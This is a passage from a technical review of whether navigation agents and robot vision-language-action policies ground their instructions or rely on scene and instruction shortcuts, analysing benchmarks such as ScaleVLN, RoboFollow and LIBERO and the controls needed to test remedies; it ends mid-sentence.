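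### What new data has to change

R2R's human-written instructions cover about 77 routes per training building. ScaleVLN averages about 3,800 because it includes every shortest route with three to five viewpoints between its ends. In navigation, scaling up therefore pairs each scene with several instructions, as the targeted remedy does, but across whole buildings. Adding buildings also pairs each kind of instruction with many scenes, so an agent that has followed "turn left at the sofa" with thousands of different sofas can't rely on one memorised place.

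A larger dataset can help even if the proportions of tasks stay the same. Suppose 90% of the demonstrations in a scene show the usual task. The instruction can add at most 0.47 bits of information on average, whatever the dataset's size. But a network could memorise the ten exceptions among 100 demonstrations by their incidental details. With 10,000 exceptions among 100,000 demonstrations, using the instruction becomes easier than memorising them. If every demonstration shows the usual task, a network that ignores the instruction fits the dataset perfectly at any size.

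ScaleVLN preserves at least one such regularity. All its routes have four to six moves, as in R2R, so an agent can still estimate its progress by counting steps. Robot data can preserve more of them. Open X-Embodiment has over a million recordings, but Xing and colleagues found that its sub-datasets share almost no tasks. In Hou and Zhao's experiments, success on five new tasks fell from 28% to 4% when they added demonstrations of 40 old tasks.

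Wang and colleagues varied the number of buildings and routes separately. With 700,000 generated routes, increasing HM3D buildings from 200 to 800 raised success from 74.8% to 76.3%. With 800 buildings, increasing routes from 700,000 to 2.9 million raised it only to 76.6%. They conclude that buildings matter more, but SPL rose by 1.4 points with more buildings and 1.7 with more routes. The sampling error of each success rate is about 0.9 points, so the ranking is uncertain.

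Faulty data can cancel the benefit of adding more. An earlier method of placing viewpoints in HM3D produced maps in which 29% of the connections passed through obstacles. Training on routes from these maps raised success in familiar buildings from 76.9% to 84.4%, but left it unchanged at 72.8% in unseen ones. Adding the Gibson buildings did not help either until an image model repaired their distorted pictures.

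### Are the generated instructions accurate enough?

ScaleVLN's 4.9 million instructions use only 172 different words, compared with 3,063 in R2R's 14,039 human-written training instructions. Wang and colleagues, who created ScaleVLN, describe its generated instructions as low in quality. When the SRDF researchers trained agents on one dataset at a time, agents trained on ScaleVLN had a 63.9% success rate in unseen buildings, compared with 65.9% for agents trained on the human-written instructions, although ScaleVLN is about 350 times larger. Generated instructions of this quality can supplement human ones but can't replace them.

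SRDF uses a navigator to find the bad instructions:

1. A pretrained vision-language model learns from the human instructions to act as the speaker. It then writes several instructions for each of about three million routes.
2. A navigator trains on these pairs and then on the human ones.
3. The navigator tries to follow each generated instruction, and a program compares its path with the original route.
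4. Pairs with an nDTW of at least 0.9 stay in the dataset. The speaker rewrites the others in the next round.
5. Pairs with a perfect SPL of 1 train the next speaker, and the cycle repeats.

The nDTW threshold is strict. With the usual 3-metre distance in the formula, a score of 0.9 allows an average deviation of about 0.32 metres per point. On a route with six viewpoints, the summed distance can't exceed 1.9 metres, less than the typical gap between neighbouring viewpoints in R2R.

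With the same image encoder throughout, the older generated data gave a 78.6% success rate, and three rounds of SRDF gave 82.4%, 83.6% and 84.4%. The first and largest gain came from a better speaker and more instructions, before any filtering. Filtering and rewriting then added two points without enlarging the dataset. Longer training may account for part of those two points, because each round started from the previous round's weights.

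The filter checks whether the navigator reproduces the route, which doesn't establish that the instruction is true. If a hallway has only one exit, the navigator may take it even when the instruction mentions a piano that isn't there. The filter then keeps the pair, although the navigator could have found the route from the scene alone. Running a vision-only navigator on the same routes would identify such cases, but the published procedure doesn't include this step.

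Wang and colleagues compared filtered instructions with human ones on 783 routes in unseen buildings. Keeping the 400 with the best nDTW raised SPICE, a measure of agreement on objects and their relations, from 23.7 to 25.4. Choosing by CLIP's image-text similarity raised it to 24.4. The nDTW filter may have partly selected easy routes, which are simpler to describe and follow.

Comparing equal numbers of instructions gives clearer evidence that quality matters. With one generated instruction per route in the original buildings, agents trained on SRDF's instructions succeeded 73.9% of the time, compared with 71.9% for older instructions. With six per route, the rates were 76.9% and 72.8%. Extra descriptions of the same route don't make the scene any less predictive of the next turn, so the benefit of six probably comes from learning to handle varied wording.

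### The leading systems of 2025 and 2026

Most recent systems work in continuous environments such as R2R-CE. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare many of these systems with their own agent, StereoNav. The table shows some of the highest success rates in unseen buildings.

| System | Input besides the instruction | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
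| AgentVLN | Forward view with depth | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| SPAN-Nav | Panoramic colour images | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| SACA | Forward colour view | 64.7% | 62.1% |
| Efficient-VLN | Forward colour view | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| StereoNav, standard data | Two forward views and the goal's location | 72.8% | 58.0% |
| StereoNav, extra data | Two forward views and the goal's location | 81.1% | 67.5% |

Wang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the amount of training data and success across the systems they reviewed, although individual systems improved with more data. The systems also differ in their cameras, models and losses, so the weak correlation doesn't show that extra data is useless. SRDF had already reached 65% on R2R-CE in 2024 with panoramic images. Some leading camera-only systems also use targeted training, such as SACA's step-aware contrastive alignment and GuidedNav's attention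 losses.

StereoNav trains with an action loss and a depth-prediction loss weighted one tenth as much. Its extra data include ScaleVLN and corrections to the agent's own attempts. The extra data raised success by 8.3 points on R2R-CE and 9.5 on RxR-CE, but the second stage of training took 688 GPU hours on top of the first stage's 176.

StereoNav's scores aren't comparable with the others because the system draws a red dot at the goal in the camera images. Adding this dot to a simpler version of the agent raised success from 34.4% to 52.3% on part of R2R-CE. In another test, moving the dot by an average of 2 metres reduced success for the version trained on standard data from 72.8% to 50.6%. The share of episodes in which the agent came near the goal at some point fell only from 76.6% to 71.5%. The instruction still described the correct stopping place, so the agent seems to have relied heavily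 on the dot to decide where to stop.

### What current navigation models rely on

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) changed part of the input to four agents built on vision-language models (CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA) and measured how far the predicted movement shifted.

Makowski and colleagues also blurred different regions of the images at 200 decision points and compared the most influential regions with those that people had marked as relevant. The most influential 1% of pixels fell inside the marked regions 48% to 66% of the time. They conclude that the agents are about as sensitive to irrelevant cues as to relevant ones. But the scores for the most influential half of the pixels suggest that people marked only between a fifth and a third of each image. If so, even 48% is well above chance, and the conclusion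 understates the agents' focus.

For text, they deleted groups of one, three or five words in about 100 samples. In 51% of cases for CorrectNav and 34% for NaVILA, the most influential word was in the phrase relevant to the next move. R2R instructions have 3.6 parts on average, so a randomly chosen word would be in that phrase about 28% of the time, and NaVILA did little better than chance. For AwareVLN, no deletion changed the movement in 48% of samples, perhaps because the model could infer the missing words from the rest of the sentence.

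Makowski and colleagues also replaced growing portions of the instruction with antonyms, starting from the beginning. CorrectNav and DualVLN didn't change their later movements until the antonyms reached the later parts of the instruction, as one would expect if they tracked which part was active. NaVILA responded mainly near the start of a route, and its later movements depended more on what it saw. These tests measure whether the agent reacts to altered words, not whether it reacts correctly, because the altered instructions have no demonstrated route. Makowski and colleagues suggest overfitting, shortcuts or limited data diversity as possible reasons for the sensitivity to irrelevant cues, but they don't vary the training data to test these explanations.

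*What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* compares 100 successful and 100 failed episodes of the agent StreamVLN, using three large multimodal models to judge whether the instruction left the direction ambiguous. On average, they rated the instruction ambiguous in 48% of failures and 23% of successes. This is weak evidence that StreamVLN uses its instructions, since ambiguous wording wouldn't affect an agent that ignored them. But ambiguous wording may also be more common on routes that are hard for other reasons, which could explain the difference.

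The same researchers changed only the images. Strong motion blur cut StreamVLN's success rate from 57.0% to 35.3%, and swinging the camera 40 degrees left and right on alternate steps cut it to 20.1%. Darkening the images by about 80% lowered it by only about four points. Training on large and varied navigation datasets had not made StreamVLN robust to severe changes in its visual input.

### More varied data for robots

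*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to use broader data to solve the problem for robots. π0.7 is a VLA with about 5 billion parameters from Physical Intelligence, which also developed π0.5. It learned from demonstrations on many robots, failed attempts, earlier models' runs, videos of people and material from the web. Its prompts can also include the current subtask, the speed and quality of the recorded attempt, whether the robot made a mistake, and pictures of the intended result. Training leaves out parts of the prompt at random so that the robot can work without them.

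Ai and colleagues ran two tests in which the instructions contradicted π0.7's training data. In the data, robots clearing tables put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the first test reversed the destinations. Other recordings showed food moving from a fridge to a microwave, and the second test reversed the direction. They report that π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both. This is good evidence that π0.7 is more sensitive to instructions, but it also has a different architecture and a memory of past images, so the improvement can't be credited to data alone.

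In the microwave task, generated pictures of the intended result were critical for success. A separate 14-billion-parameter image model turned the command into a picture, and π0.7 acted to reach the pictured state. The whole system followed the instruction, but the policy may have depended more on the picture than on the words. OBEYED-VLA hides every object that the instruction doesn't need, so its policy may also depend more on the image than on the words.

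Two experiments separate the effects of variety and quantity. In one, removing the 20% of data with the most varied tasks lowered performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random 20%. Variety therefore mattered even when the datasets were the same size, although the varied portion may also have contained more of the skills that the new tasks required. In the other, Ai and colleagues trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their laundry-folding data, with and without labels for speed and quality. More data kept improving performance when the labels were included, but adding lower-quality data without them could make performance worse.

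The labels help because, without them, "fold the shirt" is paired with both good and bad folding. They lower H(a | v, ℓ), the remaining uncertainty about the action given the scene and the instruction. They don't make an object's name any more necessary, so this experiment doesn't explain the results on the reversed tasks.

### Scale and targeted training on the same data

During pretraining, ScaleVLN's agent learns both to imitate actions and to predict hidden words in the instruction, a task related to instruction reconstruction. On the same generated data, pretraining on actions alone gave 74.2% success in unseen buildings, and adding word prediction raised this to 76.6%. A language loss was therefore still useful with millions of generated instructions. Adding a third task, predicting the content of hidden image regions, lowered success slightly to 75.8%, so not every extra loss helps.

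Comparisons between separate projects are rougher because the agents and training sets differ. GOAT's causal modules added 2.5 points to a baseline of 75.3%. ScaleVLN's data added 5.2 points to a baseline of 72.9%, but this needed nearly five million new pairs.

Robot studies that keep the recordings fixed show larger gains from targeted training. Glossop and colleagues raised success from 17% to 50% by adding counterfactual labels to existing recordings. Kondoh and colleagues raised success on changed tasks from 25% to 41% by reweighting existing demonstrations. Neither study tested whether the advantage would persist with a dataset as broad as π0.7's. That would require training on a small and a large dataset, each with and without the targeted method, and then testing the models with different instructions in the same scene.

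## How much of the reported gain comes from better use of the instruction?

Even when two policies learn from the same recordings, the one with a grounding remedy may score higher for reasons unrelated to the instruction. An extra loss can act as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The remedy may also add data or parameters, or improve the arm's movements. Researchers have sometimes chosen its settings using the test itself. Each of these explanations has a control that would rule it out.

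| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Regularisation | Keep the remedy but scramble its content, for example by using labels from other demonstrations |
| More data | Give the baseline as many extra demonstrations, without the property that is supposed to help |
| Better motor control | Record which object the agent tries to reach, separately from whether it completes the task |
| More parameters | Add a module of the same size without the remedy's loss |
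| Tuning on the test distribution | Choose settings on separate data, then test the same weights on usual and changed instructions |

Few studies run more than one or two of these checks. Parvaneh and colleagues found that random blends of two buildings produced most of the gain they got from searched blends. To control for architecture, Lian and colleagues compared LangForce, which discounts what the scene predicts, with a version that had only its action queries. The full method scored nine points higher on SimplerEnv. However, their discussion of the ablation gives the full method 63.5%, not the 66.5% in their tables, which would reduce the gain to six points.

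*LA4VLA* is better controlled. It pretrains policies on instructions and movements without images, and compares them with policies that have the same architecture, training budget and fine-tuning data. It also finds that the pretrained policy still predicts movements in the instructed direction when the instruction and the scene conflict.

### Pretraining on the wrong instructions

In *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?*, Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2023) scrambled the instructions used to pretrain two navigation models. HAMT chooses its own steps, and VLN-BERT ranks routes. After pretraining, both models learned from correct human instructions in R2R as usual. The models are now outdated, but the same experiment would work for any newer agent. The table gives success rates in unseen buildings.

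| Instructions in pretraining | HAMT | VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.8% | 54.7% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| All words shuffled | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| Assigned to random routes | 51.8% | 54.2% |
| Empty text | 27.2% | 28.7% |
| No pretraining | 45.8% | 44.3% |

Pretraining on correct instructions raised HAMT's success by 12 points, and pretraining on instructions for the wrong routes raised it by 6. Half of the gain therefore didn't require the instructions to match the routes. For VLN-BERT, nearly all of the gain didn't require a match, or about two thirds of it using the appendix's figure of 50.9% for random routes. These figures measure only the benefit of pretraining. The final agents may still have used their instructions, since fine-tuning could teach them to.

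Pretraining with empty text gave far worse results than no pretraining, probably because it damaged the language encoder more than fine-tuning could repair. Using empty text as the control would therefore have exaggerated the value of correct instructions. Fluent instructions for the wrong route are a fairer control.

HAMT did use the words in its instructions during pretraining, but their order within sentences made little difference. It predicted the next action correctly 73.1% of the time with correct instructions and 73.8% with the words shuffled within sentences. With instructions for random routes, accuracy was about ten points lower, at 63.0%, which is about the same as with no text (63.4%).

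Word order mattered more on RxR, which has longer instructions and routes. Shuffling all the words lowered HAMT's success rate from 51.4% to 41.3%. Pretraining with instructions for random routes gave 45.4%, compared with 34.7% without pretraining, so it still produced more than half of the gain.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the amount of data separately from its quality. HAMT reached 57.7% after pretraining on about a million generated instructions alone. When they cut the generated data to the size of the human data, it reached 53.5%, almost the same as with human instructions (53.7%). They conclude that the number of routes matters more than the quality of the instructions. Quality still has some effect, since SRDF's instructions later beat older ones by two points when the number of instructions was equal.

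### Irrelevant cues in visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about an image. The question alone often predicts the answer, so the usual shortcut is to ignore the image, the reverse of the scene shortcut. Around 2020, researchers tried to make these models use the image and tested them on data where the old association between question and answer failed. Their models are obsolete, but experiments on language-conditioned agents now have the same design and can go wrong in the same ways.

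In the VQA-CP dataset, the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train a model to base its answers on image regions that people consider relevant. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) also used these methods to train models on irrelevant and random regions. The baseline scored 40.1% on the test. HINT scored 48.2% with relevant regions, 48.0% with irrelevant ones and 48.1% with random ones. SCR scored 49.1% to 49.2% in all three cases.

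A model trained with a penalty that pushed all answer scores towards zero on 1% of the training examples, without using any marked regions, reached 48.9% accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work as regularisers, making the model rely less on which answers were common in training, which helps when the test has different common answers. HINT's accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On an ordinary dataset, where the common answers are the same in training and validation, its validation accuracy was 61.3%, below the baseline's 64.4%.

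*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) disputes the extent of this negative result, arguing that many training and test examples lacked the visual information needed to answer the question. In one dataset, a common method of matching objects to questions marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while a stricter method found 2.6. Scrambling labels that are already poor will make little difference. For the same reason, automatic step labels for robots and navigation agents need checking before they are compared with scrambled ones.

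### Scoring well by avoiding the usual answer

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) describes another problem with VQA-CP, which is that answers common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa. A program that ignored the image and guessed answers in inverse proportion to their training frequency got 83% of yes/no questions right, compared with 73% for the best published method in the paper's comparison. Its accuracy was 55% on held-out questions with the training distribution.

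Researchers could miss such failures because most of them tuned their methods on the test set. They also measured ordinary performance after retraining on a more balanced dataset, so the two scores came from different models. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both distributions and tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method. They also ask for repeated training runs when gains are small, and for evidence that a regulariser's effect varies with its strength.

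A changed-instruction test for robots can have the same flaw. Suppose a table holds a bowl and a cup, every demonstration moves the bowl, and every test instruction names the cup. A policy that avoids the usual object will choose correctly every time without using the instruction. If half the test instructions name the bowl, the same policy will be right only half the time. This check is particularly important for methods such as Counterfactual Action Guidance, which push the arm away from what it would do without an instruction.

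### Separating the choice of target from the movement

*RoboFollow*, a simulated benchmark that Guo, Xie and colleagues published in September 2026, addresses several of these problems. It has 75 training tasks, each with 50 demonstrations, in six groups that share a starting scene. The groups contain 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4 tasks. With equally common tasks, the scene entropy is

(64/75) log₂ 16 + (7/75) log₂ 7 + (4/75) log₂ 4 = 3.78 bits

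The four LIBERO suites average 0.88 bits, and nearly all of that comes from Goal. A policy therefore can't tell from the first image which task to do. The tasks cover four families: positions relative to other objects, object properties such as colour and size, constraints on the route or final orientation, and simple logic such as "not" and "if".

Guo and colleagues test each family at four levels:

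- L0 uses the training scenes and instructions.
- L1 keeps the instruction but rearranges the scene, usually by swapping objects.
- L2 keeps the layout but combines familiar words in a new way.
- L3 changes both.

For example, a policy may learn to pick up "the block to the right of the red ball". At L1, the red and green balls swap places, so the phrase refers to a different block. At L2, the balls are back in their usual places and the instruction asks for the block to the left of the red cylinder. The training data includes the movements needed at every level, which limits how much motor skill affects the results.

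The scoring further separates motor skill from intent. It divides each task into up to three stages and scores each stage for intent, which is whether the arm goes for the right object, place or route, and for execution, which is whether it completes the movement. Part of the credit depends on stopping when the task is done. Averaging the intent scores of the four families gives these results.

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | All levels |
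|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.1 | 56.0 | 38.5 | 36.1 | 55.7 |
| π0.5, empty instruction | 14.9 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| π0 | 93.6 | 43.5 | 26.7 | 29.8 | 48.4 |

π0.5 clearly uses its instructions, since its average intent score falls from 55.7 to 12.3 without them. In the first family at L0, it then completes 6.3% of episodes. That is one in 16, the rate for a policy that always does the same one of the 16 tasks.

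But the policies often use the instruction without finding the object it describes. When objects change places in the first family, π0.5's intent score drops from 99.1 to 45.5, and π0's drops from 98.2 to 0.0. These drops fit the instruction shortcut, in which a policy uses the words to recall a memorised place. Poor motor control can't explain most of the decline, because π0.5's average execution score is 53.0, close to its intent score.

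Scoring which target the policy selects is also more informative than measuring a change inside the network. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) finds that changing the instruction alters a policy's internal computation, and that the named target can still be recovered from it, but the policy often keeps selecting the old target.

### Retesting four remedies

Guo and colleagues then tested LangForce, classifier-free guidance, a stronger vision-language model, and training on questions about images. They used only 16 tasks and 800 demonstrations from the second family, object properties. Lian and colleagues built LangForce on QwenGR00T, which joins the Qwen3-VL vision-language model to an action head from NVIDIA's GR00T. The table gives intent scores.

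| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6 | 75.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| π0.5, guidance 1.2 | 55.9 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| π0.5, guidance 1.5 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 28.6 | 24.6 |
| QwenGR00T | 67.9 | 6.3 | 31.1 | 14.8 |
| With general image questions | 60.1 | 3.5 | 26.4 | 18.9 |
| With questions about the scene | 68.2 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 0.0 |
| With both kinds of question | 66.6 | 2.9 | 30.8 | 0.0 |
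| LangForce | 65.1 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 |

Qwen3-VL correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in the scene, while π0.5's fine-tuned vision-language model answered three. QwenGR00T, which uses Qwen3-VL, still followed instructions much less well than π0.5, so understanding the scene wasn't enough to make it follow instructions well. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vision-language model, because the two policies also have different action heads and pretraining. Adding image questions during training, which should preserve the model's understanding, gave no consistent improvement.

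In the retest, LangForce did no better than QwenGR00T at any level, and worse at L2 and L3. Its execution score at L0 was also lower (44.2 against 63.1), which suggests that it may not have trained well on so few demonstrations. Lian and colleagues reported gains over the same architecture of 11.3 points on SimplerEnv and 4.8 on RoboCasa, but those are gains in success rate, so they could reflect better movement or perception.

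Lian and colleagues designed LangForce to make better use of recordings in which the scene nearly determines the instruction, and they recommend collecting ambiguous scenes as the more fundamental remedy. The retest uses an ambiguous scene with 16 tasks, so ordinary imitation already has to use the instruction. The result is good evidence that LangForce doesn't automatically teach a policy to interpret new combinations of words, but it doesn't test LangForce on the data it was meant for. Guo and colleagues also report no repeated training runs for these comparisons.

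Guidance made every score worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that guidance works when the scene has one usual task, because the prediction without an instruction is then stable. With 16 possible tasks, that prediction may point towards any of them. Suppose the instructed movement is straight ahead and the uninstructed one is 4 cm to the left. Guidance at a scale of 1.5 then pushes the arm 2 cm to the right of the instructed movement. If the next uninstructed movement is 4 cm to the right, guidance pushes the arm 2 cm to the left.

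Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* that their form of guidance raised π0's average success over nine versions of the LIBERO instructions from 52.4% to 64.5%, and π0.5's from 75.9% to 84.4%. Some of this gain can't come from better use of the instruction. On the version called "Blank", π0's success rose from 25.2% to 63.4% and π0.5's from 50.1% to 70.5%. If the instruction there is empty, as the name suggests, the predictions with and without it are identical, so guidance has no difference to amplify.

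The improvement may instead come from training the policy to act without an instruction. π0.5's 70.5% is close to the 71.4% average of Lian and colleagues' instruction-masked policy on the four LIBERO suites, where the task can be inferred from most scenes. On new combinations of familiar objects, guidance alone slightly lowered π0.5's average success, from 49.7% to 48.0%, a result more consistent with the retest than the headline gains are.

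### More demonstrations of the same layout

Guo and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning of π0.5 on the same 16 tasks. Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised the intent score at every level, but the gap between L0 and L2 stayed at about 55 points. Increasing the number of wordings per instruction from one to five raised the L1 score from 72.8 to 79.0 and the L3 score from 41.5 to 53.0, but the L2 score hardly changed (31.6 to 32.0). Training for 6,000 steps instead of 2,000 raised the L0 and L2 scores but lowered the L1 score from 79.2 to 75.7.

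None of these changes gave the policy a new layout to learn from, so the same words still went with the same place, as in LIBERO Goal. Training on several layouts and testing on others would show how much of the failure comes from this restriction. The L1 layouts can't be used for training, because they would then no longer be new at test time.

A small trial with a real arm supports the same conclusion as the simulations, though less clearly. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at instructions from its training data and in 6 of 40 attempts at new instructions involving the same objects. The two sets contained different tasks, so a difference in difficulty may explain part of the drop. In one attempt at a new instruction, the arm moved toward the blue cube when the instruction named the red one.

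## Do agents move to other shortcuts?

In RoboFollow, π0.5 used its instructions but often went to the wrong object after two objects had changed places. This suggests that training an agent to use its instructions may only replace the scene shortcut with the instruction shortcut. Researchers have measured such replacements in image classifiers, but in robot policies they have mostly found several shortcuts at the same time. Few experiments measure two shortcuts both with and without a remedy. In most of those, reducing one shortcut left the other about as strong as before or weaker.

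### Three patterns and the evidence for each

An agent that still fails after a remedy may fit any of three patterns. In shortcut substitution, suppressing one shortcut makes the agent rely more on another. In persistence, the agent already relied on another shortcut, which the remedy did not affect. The third pattern is return, in which the same wrong behaviour comes back in response to a new cue. For example, a policy may stop recognising a scene by its background, then start recognising it by its lighting and go on doing the scene's usual task.

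| Claim | Measurement it needs |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Reliance on both shortcuts, with and without the remedy, in otherwise identical policies. One falls and the other rises. |
| Persistence | The same comparison. One falls and the other stays about the same. |
| Return | Tests of one wrong behaviour with several cues, with and without the remedy. The original cue loses its effect and a new one gains it. |

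Even a before-and-after count can mislead, because one shortcut can hide another. Suppose that in 100 episodes an arm goes to the scene's usual target 80 times, to the named object's memorised place 10 times, and to the object itself 10 times. After a remedy, the counts are 20, 40 and 40. Visits to the memorised place have quadrupled, but they still make up half of the episodes in which the arm doesn't go to the usual target (10 of 20 before, 40 of 80 after). The arm may not have switched shortcuts, because the instruction shortcut may have been just as strong before, with fewer chances to appear. Testing both versions of the policy in scenes that have no usual target would show whether it was.

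### The precedent in image classification

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) measured substitution directly in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They made composite pictures of cars and trained models to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also had an urban or rural background and an extra object, such as a stop sign or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. The test measured how far accuracy fell when only the background or only the object was misleading.

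One remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation, gives more weight to whichever labelled group of examples has the highest loss. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points. Ordinary training has a range because Li and colleagues used three methods to choose when to stop training.

| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 to 15.4 | 11.0 to 11.3 |
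| Remedy with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Remedy with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Remedy with both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 |

Each remedy that used labels for only one shortcut suppressed that shortcut but more than doubled the effect of the other. This happened because 4.75% of the training pictures have a misleading background and a matching object, while only 0.25% have a misleading background and a misleading object. The object therefore matches the car in 95% of the pictures with a misleading background. Giving these pictures more weight makes the background less useful but leaves the object as useful as before.

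With both sets of labels, both shortcuts weakened, so substitution isn't inevitable. A method called EIIL infers the groups from a partly trained model, and which shortcut remains stronger can depend on how long that model trained. After one pass through the data, the drops were 4.2 points for the background and 24.7 for the object. After two passes, they were 21.5 and 6.8. Models learned the background cue first, so a model from the first pass mainly helped EIIL find that cue.

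The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, contain a watermark. Adding a watermark to test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points after ordinary training and by 36 after training that varied the texture of images. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point difference is three pictures.

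Robot data are likely to contain more than two shortcuts, and a remedy will usually target only some of them. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) identifies the same problem in image data and notes that there is no theory of when suppressing one shortcut strengthens another.

### Where six robot policies go

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran six VLAs in five LIBERO-Object scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. One test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the requested object's old location in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object. The sixth, π0.5, closed it on the moved object in 42 of 200. But an arm that goes to the old location could be following either the scene or the instruction, because the scene's usual task also requires reaching there.

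Zhang and colleagues separated the two by keeping the scene unchanged and changing the instruction to name a different object in it. They chose pairs of scenes and instructions for which the scene shortcut, the instruction shortcut and grounding would each lead the gripper to a different place. The table gives the number of episodes in which the gripper first closed at each place.

| Policy | Scene's usual target | Named object's training place | Named object | Elsewhere |
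|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly took the scene shortcut, while the three π models mostly took the instruction shortcut. A success rate would not have shown this difference, because almost none of these episodes could count as a success.

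The table compares models that differ in architecture and pretraining. None is another model with a remedy applied, so the results don't show that a remedy caused a shift from one shortcut to the other. The fine-tuning data also differed. The versions of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA in this test were specific to the Object suite, where each layout has one task. The π models had also trained on suites such as Goal, where a policy needs the instruction. The difference in data can't fully explain the results, because SmolVLA's version, like the π models, was not specific to Object, yet it mostly followed the scene.

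The table shows that two shortcuts can coexist in one policy. SmolVLA took the instruction shortcut in 30 episodes, and π0.5 took the scene shortcut in 36.

### A target that the policy represents but does not pick up

*Encoded but Not in Control* reports a different result for π0.5 in a similar test. When the instruction named another object in a LIBERO-Object scene, the arm headed for the original target in 86.5% of trials and for the named object in 13.0%. Zhang and colleagues had found that π0.5 reached the scene's usual target in only 18% of episodes.

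The choice of scenes may explain part of the difference. Every target in LIBERO-Object stood at one of two places during training, so the original target now often stands where the named object stood in training. Going to that place is consistent with both shortcuts, and Zhang and colleagues left out such cases. The two groups may also have used different fine-tuned versions of π0.5.

Three other policies stayed with the original target in 96.3% to 98.3% of trials: NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which also learn to predict future images. On real robots, π0.5 did so in 80.8% of trials and GR00T in 94.2%.

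The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. The probes accurately identified the newly named target even though the arm usually went to the old one. This shows that the name was still present in the activations, but the network may not have located the object, because a probe could identify the target from traces of the word alone.

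Changing the named object also altered the movements that the researchers read out from the network's intermediate layers. But random sentences altered them more, so a large internal change doesn't show that the policy is responding correctly. Random sentences lowered π0.5's success at the original task from 98.2% to 64.9% in Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% in Goal. The policy was therefore sensitive to its instructions in both suites, but much less so in Object, where the scene reveals the task.

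These findings show that the scene shortcut can exist alongside information about the right target. They don't show whether a remedy leads agents to a different shortcut, or whether the original one later returns, because they don't include a comparison of the same policy with and without a remedy. In π0.5 and GR00T, internal representations were organised more by scene and less by object after fine-tuning than before. This change may be how fine-tuning creates the scene shortcut, but it doesn't show that one shortcut replaced another.

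### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement in two ways. It can influence how the network represents the image, and the action part then uses that representation. Zhang and colleagues call this route the grounding pathway. The action part can also use the instruction directly.

They blocked each pathway in turn by masking the relevant attention connections in every layer, without retraining the policy. They then moved the objects and repeated the test. In two of the five tasks, the moved object was where another task's target had been in training, so the arm could have reached it by going to that memorized location. The middle column excludes those cases. Each row covers 200 episodes.

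| Pathway blocked | First closed on the moved object | First closed at its old place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 |
| Both | 4 | 86 |

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated correct reaches, so π0.5 had been using the image to find the named object. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled correct reaches and raised task success from 15 episodes to 81, so that pathway had been pulling the arm towards the old place. In a repeat with 250 episodes per condition, π0.5 made 35 correct reaches with neither pathway blocked, none with the grounding pathway blocked and 71 with the direct pathway blocked.

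The conflict doesn't appear in ordinary tests, because locating the object and remembering its place lead to the same movement in the original scenes. Even with the direct pathway blocked in those scenes, π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes.

Blocking both pathways removes the instruction's influence. The arm then closed at one of the suite's two training places in 160 of 200 episodes, 86 at the object's old place and 74 at the other. Reaching for a familiar place therefore doesn't require an instruction. No training took place between the conditions, so this habit is an example of persistence and can't have developed in response to the blocking.

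The same failure can have different causes in different policies. In π0, blocking either pathway produced no correct reaches. When an object moved, π0's attention to the object's name didn't follow it to its new place, but π0.5's did. Suppressing the instruction shortcut helps only if the policy can still find the object.

### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned this diagnosis into a run-time method called pathway-separated guidance. Let a be the movement the policy predicts, g the change in it due to the grounding pathway, and d the change due to the direct pathway. They estimate g and d by blocking each pathway and subtracting the resulting prediction from a. The guided movement is

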